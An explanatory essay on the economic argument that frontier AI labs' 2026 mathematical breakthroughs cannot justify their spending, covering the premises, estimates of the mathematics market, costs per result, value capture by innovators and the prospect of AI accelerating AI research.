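# The economic case against frontier AI as a mainly mathematical tool: market size, costs and the commercial value of research results

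## The argument and the terms it uses

The small-market argument is a criticism of the economics of frontier AI, the business of building the most capable AI models. It holds that these models achieve their most impressive results in fields, above all mathematics, that are too small and too unusual to justify what the models cost. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called labs. In 2026 their models solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, while the labs committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. The dispute is over whether the mathematical results are a reason to expect the labs to earn that money back.

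### The Erdős result and Newport's email

One clear statement of the argument dates from May 2026. On May 20 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid does slightly better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in that exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014. This is a large step in theory,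 but the gain is tiny in practice because n^0.014 does not reach 2 until n passes 10^21.

According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, this was the first AI proof that the top mathematics journal would probably have published if humans had done the work alone. Accounts differ on how much people contributed. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) lists OpenAI as the paper's only author, with Lijie Chen using the model and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verifying the proof. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about technology, describes a larger human role, in which professional mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrote it as a short, conventional proof.

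Newport's account comes from an email to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, published it on May 21. Most of the email is about mathematics, and Newport is enthusiastic about AI's role there. The business point takes up one paragraph. Spelled out, and with one premise added that the full argument needs, it runs as follows:

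1. The labs' most impressive results are in mathematics and computer coding.
2. Professional mathematics is among the smallest and least lucrative of markets.
3. Success in mathematics depends on features of the field that most paid work lacks.
4. If a model were brilliant in some general way, its maker would have shown it off on work that earns or saves companies a great deal of money.
5. The labs' spending can pay off only with very large revenue.

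The conclusion is that the results do not support the spending.

Newport states premises 1, 2 and 4 almost in those words, but only outlines premise 3 in the email. There, Newport compares OpenAI to the drunk who looks for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better, and warns against generalizing from mathematics and coding to other uses. Newport gives more detail in a podcast episode on the same result. According to Summify's summary, *Did AI Just “Solve” Math?*, Newport says mathematics and programming suit these models because they have structured language, clear standards of correctness, plentiful training data, and expert users willing to put up with complicated tools.

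Premise 5, about spending, comes from other critics, not from Newport. His email does not mention how much the labs spend, and he concludes only that the announcement "isn’t necessarily good news for OpenAI". Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, argued in November that the models may not improve fast enough "to justify the trillions being invested".

### Where the premises are open to dispute

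OpenAI rejected premise 3 in the announcement. It described the model as a general-purpose reasoner that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. It also argued that a model able to keep a complicated argument coherent would be useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. Marcus replied that outsiders could not judge because they did not know how OpenAI had trained the model, what it cost to run, or how many attempts had failed. OpenAI had partly addressed the last point by publishing success rates on this one problem at different amounts of computing. But it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the announcement gives no tally for the rest.

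In Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026), the pseudonymous Post-Postdoc also accepts that there is a boundary, but draws it between deductive fields, where reasoning alone settles a question, and inductive ones, which need experiments. On this view, physics is partly out of AI's reach because only experiment can decide between two theories that both work on paper. This test differs from Newport's. Tax law, for example, has no experiments, but it often lacks a clear standard of correctness.

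Premise 4 is an inference from absence, so it depends on an assumption about what a lab would choose to show. A lab has ordinary reasons to choose a theorem, since outsiders can check a proof and know who produced it, whereas a process automated inside an insurance company is private, slow to measure and partly the customer's achievement. A mathematician commenting under Marcus's post agreed with Newport that there is no demand for pure mathematics outside the profession, but called the subject perfect advertising for AI companies because the public associates it with enormous intelligence and some of its results are easy to verify. Newport also suspects that marketing was much of the purpose. But if mathematics makes the best advertisement, a lab would use it whether its model was narrow or general, so the choice is weak evidence of which it is. The premise would be stronger if the labs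 had no commercial success to point to.

In premise 1, Newport names coding and mathematics as the two areas that suit these models, but premise 2 is true only of mathematics. Programming is a large and well-paid occupation, and coding tools are already a major source of the labs' revenue. StationLM's *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?* (2026) includes the transcript of a podcast episode from May 14, a week before the email, in which Newport explains why coding tools took off. He says that programming languages are highly structured text and that there is plenty of material with known right and wrong answers. The labs also spent a year or more building software around the models, much of it hand-written rules, to plan the work and check each step. The site's summary of the episode lists professional software development as a viable commercial use.

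So the features that premise 3 picks out do not make a field poor, since they fit both a field with almost no buyers and one with a great many. The small-market argument can survive this, but it has to rely less on mathematicians having little money and more on the claim that coding is an exception, with few other large fields like it. Newport's own account does not settle whether that claim is true. He compares the uses of AI to tributaries of a river, which the labs must explore separately, and says that nobody knows in advance which ones will prove navigable. This uncertainty is a good reason not to infer success in accounting from success in geometry, but it does not justify predicting failure in accounting.

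### The mathematics since May

The results that prompted the email now look modest. On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that OpenAI had written the full result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It also records that Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about parallel work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's observation that most of the October results came from a single prompt. On November 20 Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,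 an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. On December 2, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

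This record undercuts two of Newport's side remarks. In May he stressed, following the mathematician Thomas Bloom, that the model had succeeded by patiently searching for a counterexample where humans expected a proof. By December that no longer described the models fairly. Binder found that explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of those that people resolved over the last decade. Newport also guessed that the model was "massively expensive to prompt", and that the future lay with smaller systems built for mathematics. Binder estimates that the computing cost of a solution averages about $110 across nine problems, excluding Navier–Stokes, a huge outlier at $2.7 million. These figures are very rough, since the labs publish little of the necessary data, but they would have to be far too low for the typical problem to be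 massively expensive.

The premises have changed less. The mathematical half of premise 1 is now much stronger. Premise 2 has not changed since May, because producing theorems faster does not by itself create buyers for them. Premise 3 is about work outside mathematics, so theorems alone cannot settle it. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote of the October release that OpenAI's vagueness about its methods left "zero idea of how generalizable the result is outside math". He thought the system might be either a real step toward general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and machine-made training data with no generality at all.

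### Three claims that go by the same name

Critics draw three different conclusions from this material, and people often defend one by giving evidence for another.

The most modest conclusion is that results in mathematics earn little. It needs only premise 2, and it is what most people seem to take from Newport's email. *About that Erdős problem*, in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, for example, offers his sentence about small markets as its answer to anyone who asks about the OpenAI announcement. A stronger conclusion, which rests on premises 3 and 4, is that the results predict little about earnings elsewhere. The strongest is that the labs cannot earn enough to cover their costs. It needs premise 5 and facts about revenue and costs that are not in the five premises. Even if the theorems are no evidence that the spending will pay off, there may be other evidence that it will.

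Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose nobody pays for theorems, but the training that produced them also makes models better at engineering, and engineering firms pay enough to cover the labs' costs. Then mathematics earns little, but it was an excellent predictor and the labs are solvent. Or suppose chip designers pay well for mathematical work, the skill carries over to nothing else, and coding tools bring in the rest of the money. Then only the claim about prediction is true. Finally, mathematics might sell well and the skill might carry over to every office job, while competing labs with nearly identical models cut prices until no profit is left. The labs then fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Marcus's financial case is largely of this last kind. He has argued since 2023 that the labs use similar techniques and data, so none can keep a lead and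 price wars wipe out profits.

Binder takes nearly the opposite view of the labs' finances, and he too treats mathematics as irrelevant to them. He writes that usefulness for coding and other valuable work justifies almost all of the labs' spending, and that skill at mathematics is "largely a side effect". If he is right, the small size of the mathematics market does not hurt the labs. But he assumes that the other work justifies the spending and does not try to show it.

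### How a lab earns and spends money

A lab pays to build a model, which is called training, and pays again each time someone uses it. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model is trained to predict missing pieces of an enormous body of human writing. In post-training, the lab gives it narrower sets of questions with known answers and adjusts it toward the correct ones. Post-training works best in a checkable domain, a field where a machine or a short procedure can determine whether an answer is correct, as with a formal proof or a program that comes with tests. If post-training on proofs also makes a model better at another task, such as drafting contracts, that improvement is called transfer. Premise 3 assumes that transfer from mathematics to most knowledge work (paid work done mainly with information, such as accounting, law or administration) is weak.

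Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Its cost grows with use, which labs measure in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Axios' *AI is changing math* describes an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude wrote 31 million tokens over a day and a half to improve a related bound. Training costs the same however many customers the model serves. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop. That is about 90 million times Binder's average cost for solving one problem.

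Revenue is what customers pay, mostly through monthly subscriptions and per-token charges to businesses and programmers. Labs often announce a run rate instead, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The two can differ a lot for a growing company. A lab that takes in $100 million in January and grows by 10 percent every month will take in about $285 million in December. It can then announce a run rate of $3.4 billion, although its revenue for the year was $2.1 billion. The run rate is the better guide to the coming year's revenue unless customers leave.

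Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product, which for a lab is mostly inference. If a task sells for $10 and uses $4 of computing, the gross margin is 60 percent. Calculations like this, per task, token or customer, are the lab's unit economics. The $6 left from the task has to help pay for salaries and training the next model, so a lab can make money on every task and still lose money overall. One-off items can also push a single quarter into profit or loss, which is why Marcus doubted that Anthropic's first projected profit would last.

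The addressable market for a product is the most that all plausible buyers would spend on it in a year. Premise 2 is that this market is very small for professional mathematics. Value capture is the share of an innovation's benefit that its maker receives as income. A published theorem may be worth a great deal to the engineers who use it but earn its discoverer nothing, because anyone can use it for free.

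Labs fix much of their spending years ahead by signing compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease future computing capacity. They often owe the money whether or not they use the machines. Customers rarely commit that far ahead, so a lab has to guess how much demand there will be when the bills arrive. Its required revenue, the yearly revenue it would need for the spending to pay off, therefore depends on assumptions about margins and growth that nobody can yet check.

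## How large the market for mathematics is

Newport gave no figure for the size of the mathematics market. Estimating it requires knowing how many people would buy and how much each would pay, and neither is well known. But even generous guesses give a total that is small compared with the labs' current sales.

### Counting the buyers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only a little over 2,000 mathematicians in 2023, with median pay of roughly $120,000. Most people who do research in mathematics teach at universities, and the bureau counts them separately. The number of papers gives a rough estimate of how many mathematicians there are worldwide. The main indexes of mathematical literature each add about 120,000 items a year, and Binder estimates that a paper takes about 0.37 years of full-time research, which implies a total of about 44,000 years of full-time work. If mathematicians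 spend half their time on research, which is a guess, there are about 89,000 of them, so 100,000 is a reasonable, slightly generous round number.

The top individual plans for ChatGPT and Claude cost $200 a month. If all 100,000 mathematicians bought one, they would pay $240 million a year, about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But many will pay nothing. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentioned a program that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best models. Free access can win paying customers later, but for now it removes some of the most likely buyers from the market.

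Serious users might need much more than a $200 plan. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues this about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic has enormous computing resources, and Alpöge has not disclosed how much of them he used. If each mathematician had $20,000 a year to spend on AI, the total would be $2 billion a year. It is hard to see where that money would come from. The Division of Mathematical Sciences at the US National Science Foundation, a main public funder of the field, spent roughly $250 million a year in the early 2020s on everything from salaries to conferences. Giving 12,500 people $20,000 each would use up all of it.

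The upper limit is higher if AI replaces the researchers and AI companies receive the money now spent on their pay. At $120,000 a year, 44,000 years of full-time research cost $5.3 billion. This estimate is also generous, because most countries pay mathematicians less than the United States does.

| What buyers pay for | Calculation | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| A $200-a-month plan, with the number of buyers estimated from papers | 89,000 × $2,400 | $210 million |
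| The same plan, with the round number of buyers | 100,000 × $2,400 | $240 million |
| A $20,000 AI budget for every mathematician | 100,000 × $20,000 | $2 billion |
| All research labor, at US pay | 44,000 × $120,000 | $5.3 billion |
| Computing to solve and formally check one problem for every paper now published | 120,000 × $1,050 | $130 million |

The last row gives a reason to doubt the one above it. Binder's average computing cost is $110 to solve a problem and another $940 to write the proof in Lean. The human labor in a paper costs about $44,000 at US pay, or about 40 times as much. If labs compete on price, the price of a result will fall toward the cost of the computing. Total spending would then stay the same only if buyers wanted about 40 times as many theorems.

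That much extra demand is unlikely, because people have to read the theorems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that human attention is the scarce resource in mathematics, and that a flood of unread manuscripts makes it harder to tell signal from noise. Bryna Kra, a mathematician at Northwestern University, says in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* that mathematicians do not adopt a proof that nobody understands. Some money now goes from the supplier to its users. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release, OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs to help people understand major results produced by AI.

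Prizes add almost nothing to the market for mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, six of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize problems were still open before September. A lab that solved all six would collect a one-time total of $6 million.

The best hope for a bigger market is probably a change in how countries pay for mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told The Washington Post that the field could come to resemble physics, with researchers amassing immense resources for hard problems and using AI models the way physicists use particle accelerators. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spends somewhat under $2 billion a year. If governments built an equivalent for mathematics and spent its whole budget on AI, the market would be several times larger than it is now but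 still small by AI labs' standards.

### Where mathematics turns into something else

A defender of the labs can fairly object that mathematicians are not the only people who use mathematics. Including other users quickly makes the market larger, but even a slightly wider definition brings in buyers who are paying for something different.

The United States had about 30,000 statisticians in 2023, roughly 15 for every mathematician. A drug company hires a statistician to find out whether a treatment works. The theorems behind the statistician's methods are already in textbooks, and the company pays for someone to apply them properly to its own data and defend the result to a regulator. Even in a profession this close to mathematical research, employers are not paying for new theorems, although a model that can prove them might also be very good at the job.

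Engineering calculation is a bigger business. MathWorks, whose program MATLAB is standard in many engineering departments, sells more than $1 billion of software a year. Its customers want established methods that run reliably and work with their other tools. Quantitative finance is larger still. The trading firm Jane Street made about $20 billion in net trading revenue in 2024. Such firms hire mathematicians and would pay a great deal for a better one, but their aim is to increase trading profits. No proof can guarantee those profits, because its premises would not include tomorrow's prices.

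Verification is the hardest case to classify, because the customer does receive a proof. In 1994 Intel had to replace Pentium processors whose division circuit gave wrong answers for certain numbers, and took a charge of $475 million. Chip makers now use formal methods to prove that some circuits meet their specifications. Cadence and Synopsys, the leading sellers of chip-design software, had combined revenue of more than $10 billion in fiscal 2024, though verification by proof is only part of what they sell.

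Even this buyer wants a chip that works, and a proof helps only if the specification describes such a chip. DeMillo and Lipton name specification as one of three structural faults in automated proof. They raised the objection as early as 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued against the movement to verify programs by formal proof. The objection is weaker for a division circuit, where everyone agrees on the right answers, than for an insurance system or a web browser, where much of the difficulty lies in saying what the program should do. Mathematics has a similar problem. About 42 percent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, however, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

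The market is worth many billions of dollars a year if it includes chips and software. This weakens premise 2 as an objection to mathematical skill in general, but does not refute it. Chip and software customers already have suppliers, and they will judge a model by how well it does their work. How much of their money a lab can win therefore depends on how well mathematical skill transfers to that work, which is the subject of premise 3.

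Investors in companies that specialize in AI for mathematics also seem to expect customers from outside the field. Harmonic, co-founded by Vlad Tenev of the brokerage Robinhood, had raised $295 million by November 2025, at a valuation of $1.45 billion. That is six times what all the world's research mathematicians together would pay in a year for a $200-a-month plan, so the valuation makes little sense unless the company finds other customers. Harmonic has pitched its checked reasoning for software in which errors have serious consequences. Axiom Math raised $64 million in seed funding in October 2025, and early press coverage named trading firms as likely customers. Neither company published sales figures with those announcements. A third company, Math Inc., makes Gauss, a system that translates human proofs into Lean and in 2025 completed a formal proof of a strong version of the prime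 number theorem in three weeks.

These companies also have to compete with the general labs. OpenAI formalized the Navier–Stokes proof with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model it sells to the public, and it gives away the Lean files for its October results. If a general model can produce a formal proof for about $940, as Binder estimates, a specialist company needs either a much better product or customers whose problems the general models handle badly.

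### What a result costs to produce

Early reports of low costs left out the cost of failed attempts. In August OpenAI released ten results from a then-internal version of Astra, and said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, or about $200 a problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the price of each result, and pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. In comments collected by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the company had tried other major problems and failed, but did not say how many. Brown added that it had not spent much on any of them.

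Marcus also complained that OpenAI had no control group. Alpöge supplied something like one when he gave the same ten problems to Fable, an Anthropic model, and had solutions to five within a day. Marcus took this as proof that OpenAI's publicity had fooled people. The comparison between the models is imperfect because Alpöge started with problems that an AI was known to have solved, and finding such problems is part of the work. But which model was better hardly matters commercially, because a competitor could supply half of OpenAI's results a day later, which makes it difficult to charge a premium for them.

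The Navier–Stokes result was far more expensive. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", using roughly 10,000 agents. An agent here is a copy of the model that works through many steps without supervision. According to OpenAI's account of the run, quoted by Willison, the agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. The Lean version took another 17 hours.

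OpenAI had applied the same effort to every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, and the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens in total. Willison calculates that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, or $50 per million tokens. On that basis, Navier–Stokes accounts for $6.5 million. Binder's figure is lower, at $2.7 million, but the gap is smaller than it looks because Binder estimates the cost of the computing while Willison uses a retail price. On either figure, the solution cost more than the $1 million prize.

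The October release finally included a count of attempts. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, or 9 percent. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 percent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems attempted. By the time Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which they consider normal for research at this level. They also cite a 45 percent success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The difference between 45 and 9 percent shows why a success rate should be quoted with the list of problems behind it.

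OpenAI said that the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive individual plan. Leech and colleagues convert this to between $100 and $1,000, and stress that the conversion is rough. The model made about 17 attempts for every full solution. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, and all 4,000 attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. This calculation leaves out a few results, including a 199-page paper that rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function from part of the region where they might lie. OpenAI said that this paper did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

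Including the failures multiplies the price of a full solution by 17, so Marcus was right that the missing count mattered. But even the top of that range is well below the $44,000 of human labor in an ordinary paper, and most of these problems were much harder than those in an ordinary paper.

The totals are also very small for a lab. At retail prices, the September and October efforts together cost less than $20 million, a small fraction of what the National Science Foundation's mathematics division spends in a year. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted by thezvi, wondered whether the labs now account for a fairly high share of all the capital spent on mathematical proofs. They do if one includes the cost of developing the models, but probably not based on the cost of using them on mathematics alone.

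The small-market argument depends on which of these costs are counted. If the labs had built their models mainly to prove theorems, a market of a few hundred million dollars would be too small to justify their cost. But Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who attended a meeting at OpenAI in August, told The Washington Post that he thinks some AI companies chose mathematics because it is "a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence". If so, the small market does not hurt the labs, much as on Binder's view, provided that mathematics is a good proxy.

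### Market size and economic worth

In 2012 the consulting firm Deloitte estimated that mathematical science research accounted for 2.8 million jobs in the United Kingdom and £208 billion of output in 2010, about 16 percent of the national total. A decade later, a French study for the research agency CNRS put the share in France at 18 percent. People who find premise 2 absurd often have figures like these in mind.

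The two sets of figures differ because they measure different things. Deloitte identified occupations that involve mathematical research or depend critically on tools derived from it, then credited mathematics with the output of the people in those occupations. If an engineer who relies on simulation software produces £80,000 of value a year, this method attributes the £80,000 to mathematics, although the engineer also needs training, a computer, electricity and an employer. The same method could attribute most of the economy to electricity, and the shares for all such necessities would add up to far more than 100 percent.

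What anyone could charge for a particular piece of mathematics depends on how much less an engineer would produce without it. For most of the mathematics in use, that loss would be large, but the mathematics is free because it is old and public. A new theorem is usually free too, and may bring no immediate gain. The Deloitte total reflects centuries of accumulated knowledge, so dividing it by the number of theorems would not give the value of the next one.

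The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One was a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners perform constantly. The standard method takes time proportional to n log n for n data points, and the new one lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. This is a real advance in theory, but it would not make any device noticeably faster. Leech and colleagues rate the zeta function result as having no practical use. It removes the randomness from some algorithms, but the random versions are already fast.

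Aaronson nonetheless thinks that anyone who harps on this misunderstands how mathematics progresses. If the relevant mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 sets of papers, he has no doubt that they would do new things with them, some of them useful. DeMillo and Lipton expect a "sterile repository of dead logical artifacts", because the release separates solving a problem from understanding it. Both positions make the value of a theorem depend on somebody understanding it, but they differ over whether anybody will. Aaronson also allows that AI models could take over the understanding and applying, though he would prefer that people did it. The limit on human attention would then matter much less, and more of the October results might find a use.

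## How a mathematical result can earn money without being sold

Anyone can use a published theorem for free, so even if the October results find a use, a lab that wants income from its mathematics has to earn money without selling the results. It can use them in its own business, sell products that depend on the same mathematical ability, take a share of what its partners earn, or use the publicity to attract customers, staff and investors.

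### Why nobody can charge for a theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the standard explanation of why research results are hard to sell. His 1962 paper, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information, which costs a lot to discover and almost nothing to copy. The first customer can pass it on to everyone else, so the seller's monopoly may not outlast the first sale. Customers also cannot judge what a piece of information is worth to them until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.

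Theorems are an extreme case, because announcing one can give away much of its practical value. A bank that wonders whether its encryption is safe only needs to hear that an attack exists. Sometimes a paper's title is enough. In late November Charles Hoskinson, who had advance knowledge of an Anthropic paper on cryptography, posted a scrambled version of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts that Michael DeBono used Gemini and Fable to recover the title by guessing plausible wordings, and that cryptographers learned from it roughly what Anthropic had found.

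A lab also cannot count on being the only supplier. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Anthropic's proof gave a slightly stronger bound, but a customer who only wanted to know whether the conjecture was true could have found out from either lab for free.

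Patents, the usual remedy for easy copying, do not cover theorems. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the US Supreme Court refused a patent on a way of converting numbers from one binary format to another because it would in effect have covered the formula itself. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods as such. A practical process that uses mathematics can still qualify. MIT held the US patent on the encryption method RSA from 1983 to 2000, although the number theory behind it was centuries old and free to use. US law also requires a human inventor, which could be a problem for a lab that advertises how little its people contributed to a result.

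AT&T tried to sell a result much like the labs' recent ones. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar of its Bell Laboratories found a fast method for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under many constraints, as in scheduling aircraft. AT&T patented the method in 1988 and sold it with a special computer for $8.9 million. By then other researchers had shown that it was closely related to an older, public method, and were writing their own versions. Few customers bought the AT&T system, but the ideas spread to planning software around the world.

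Three years before Arrow, Richard Nelson reached similar conclusions in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). He argued that companies spend too little on basic research because its findings prove useful in unexpected places, often long afterwards and in someone else's industry. A company with many lines of business has a better chance of using what it finds. One of his examples was Du Pont, which in the late 1920s let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long molecules with no product in mind, on the theory that a company with so many chemical businesses could use almost any breakthrough. The work led to nylon. An AI lab with one general model and customers in every industry looks a little like Du Pont, but Du Pont also owned the factories that made the nylon.

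Nelson had assumed that nobody could patent basic scientific findings, but conceded in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006) that this was wrong for much of science. Nearly a century earlier, a US court had upheld a patent on purified adrenaline because adrenaline never occurs pure in nature, and biologists later used the same reasoning to claim proteins and genes. The Supreme Court ruled out patents on isolated genes in 2013. Mathematicians cannot make the purification argument, because a theorem has no purified form.

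The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviewed the theoretical objections to public support for research and upheld the general presumption that, without such support, too little money goes into new knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, yet they pay for mathematics. Either this spending is a gift, or they expect to recover it in some way other than selling the results.

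### How much an innovator keeps

Even innovators who can use patents keep little of the benefit. In a 2004 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction.

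The 2.2 percent follows from two of Nordhaus's estimates, that innovators keep about 7 percent of the benefit at first and that competition erodes their share by about 20 percent a year. If an innovation saves its users $100 a year forever, its maker earns $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than a dollar a year after ten years. At a discount rate of 9 percent, which reproduces his result, the maker's earnings are worth $26 today and the total savings about $1,210. Nordhaus inferred these shares from profits and productivity across the whole economy, so a single company can do far better or worse. The share is probably lower for theorems, since the initial share is close to zero.

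In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece explained that when rivals can easily copy an invention, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the "complementary assets" needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution or a service network. One of his examples was EMI, a British music and electronics company that brought the CT scanner to the United States in 1973. The machine was so complicated that hospitals needed training and repairs, which EMI was poorly equipped to provide. By 1979 it had lost the lead to companies such as General Electric, and by 1981 it had left the business.

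*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) applies Teece's framework to the labs. The labs already pay part of their income for distribution. In 2025, 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which took about 16 percent of those sales in fees. These companies also rent computing to Anthropic and may sell competing models.

### The lab as its own customer

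Arrow saw that an inventor without legal protection could still keep a monopoly on information by using it privately. He thought this a poor solution, because the inventor may be worse at exploiting a discovery than somebody else. But few companies are better placed than an AI lab to exploit discoveries that make computing cheaper.

The best evidence comes from Google. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system that tries to improve a collection of computer programs. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the promising ones, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best become the starting point for the next round. One of the resulting programs assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers so that fewer machines run out of either memory or processing power while the other goes unused. Google said this program recovered an average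 of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another program sped up a core calculation in Gemini by 23 percent, which cut the model's training time by 1 percent.

These percentages apply to very large bills. If Google's machines cost $50 billion a year to own and run (an illustrative figure), 0.7 percent of that is $350 million a year. That is more than all the world's research mathematicians would pay for $200-a-month plans.

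But none of these savings came from a theorem. AlphaEvolve found new mathematics, including a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs, but Google reported no savings from that discovery. The same procedure of proposing, scoring and trying again produced both the mathematics and the savings. The mathematics is therefore evidence that the procedure works, though it has little commercial value itself. In December 2025 Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers, who supply their own starting program and test. Google charges them for the search, and they benefit from whatever it finds.

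The 2025 figures come from Google alone. Savings of this kind are also limited, because a lab cannot save more than it spends and each further improvement to the same program is usually harder to find. A one-time cut of 1 percent in a $10 billion development bill saves $100 million, which is useful but does not change whether the business as a whole makes money.

A much larger claim is that the ability behind the proofs will speed up AI research. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The company said AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it had in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated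 from this data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind that month, as he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and a major reason is how quickly it advanced in mathematics.

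The comparison with mathematics is reasonable because a lab can measure loss automatically, much as Lean checks a proof. A model can therefore propose changes to the training method and test which ones work. But a computer can often check a proof quickly, while a serious trial of a new training method can occupy many chips for days or weeks. A lab also can't tell from a fall in loss alone what caused it, since more computing and better data lower loss too.

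Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers or computing. Their model has two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

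(effect of algorithms on discovery) + (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on discovery) > 1,

where each effect is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The total is 0.7, so progress slows down. If the last effect doubles to 2, the total rises to 1.2 and each advance makes the next one come faster.

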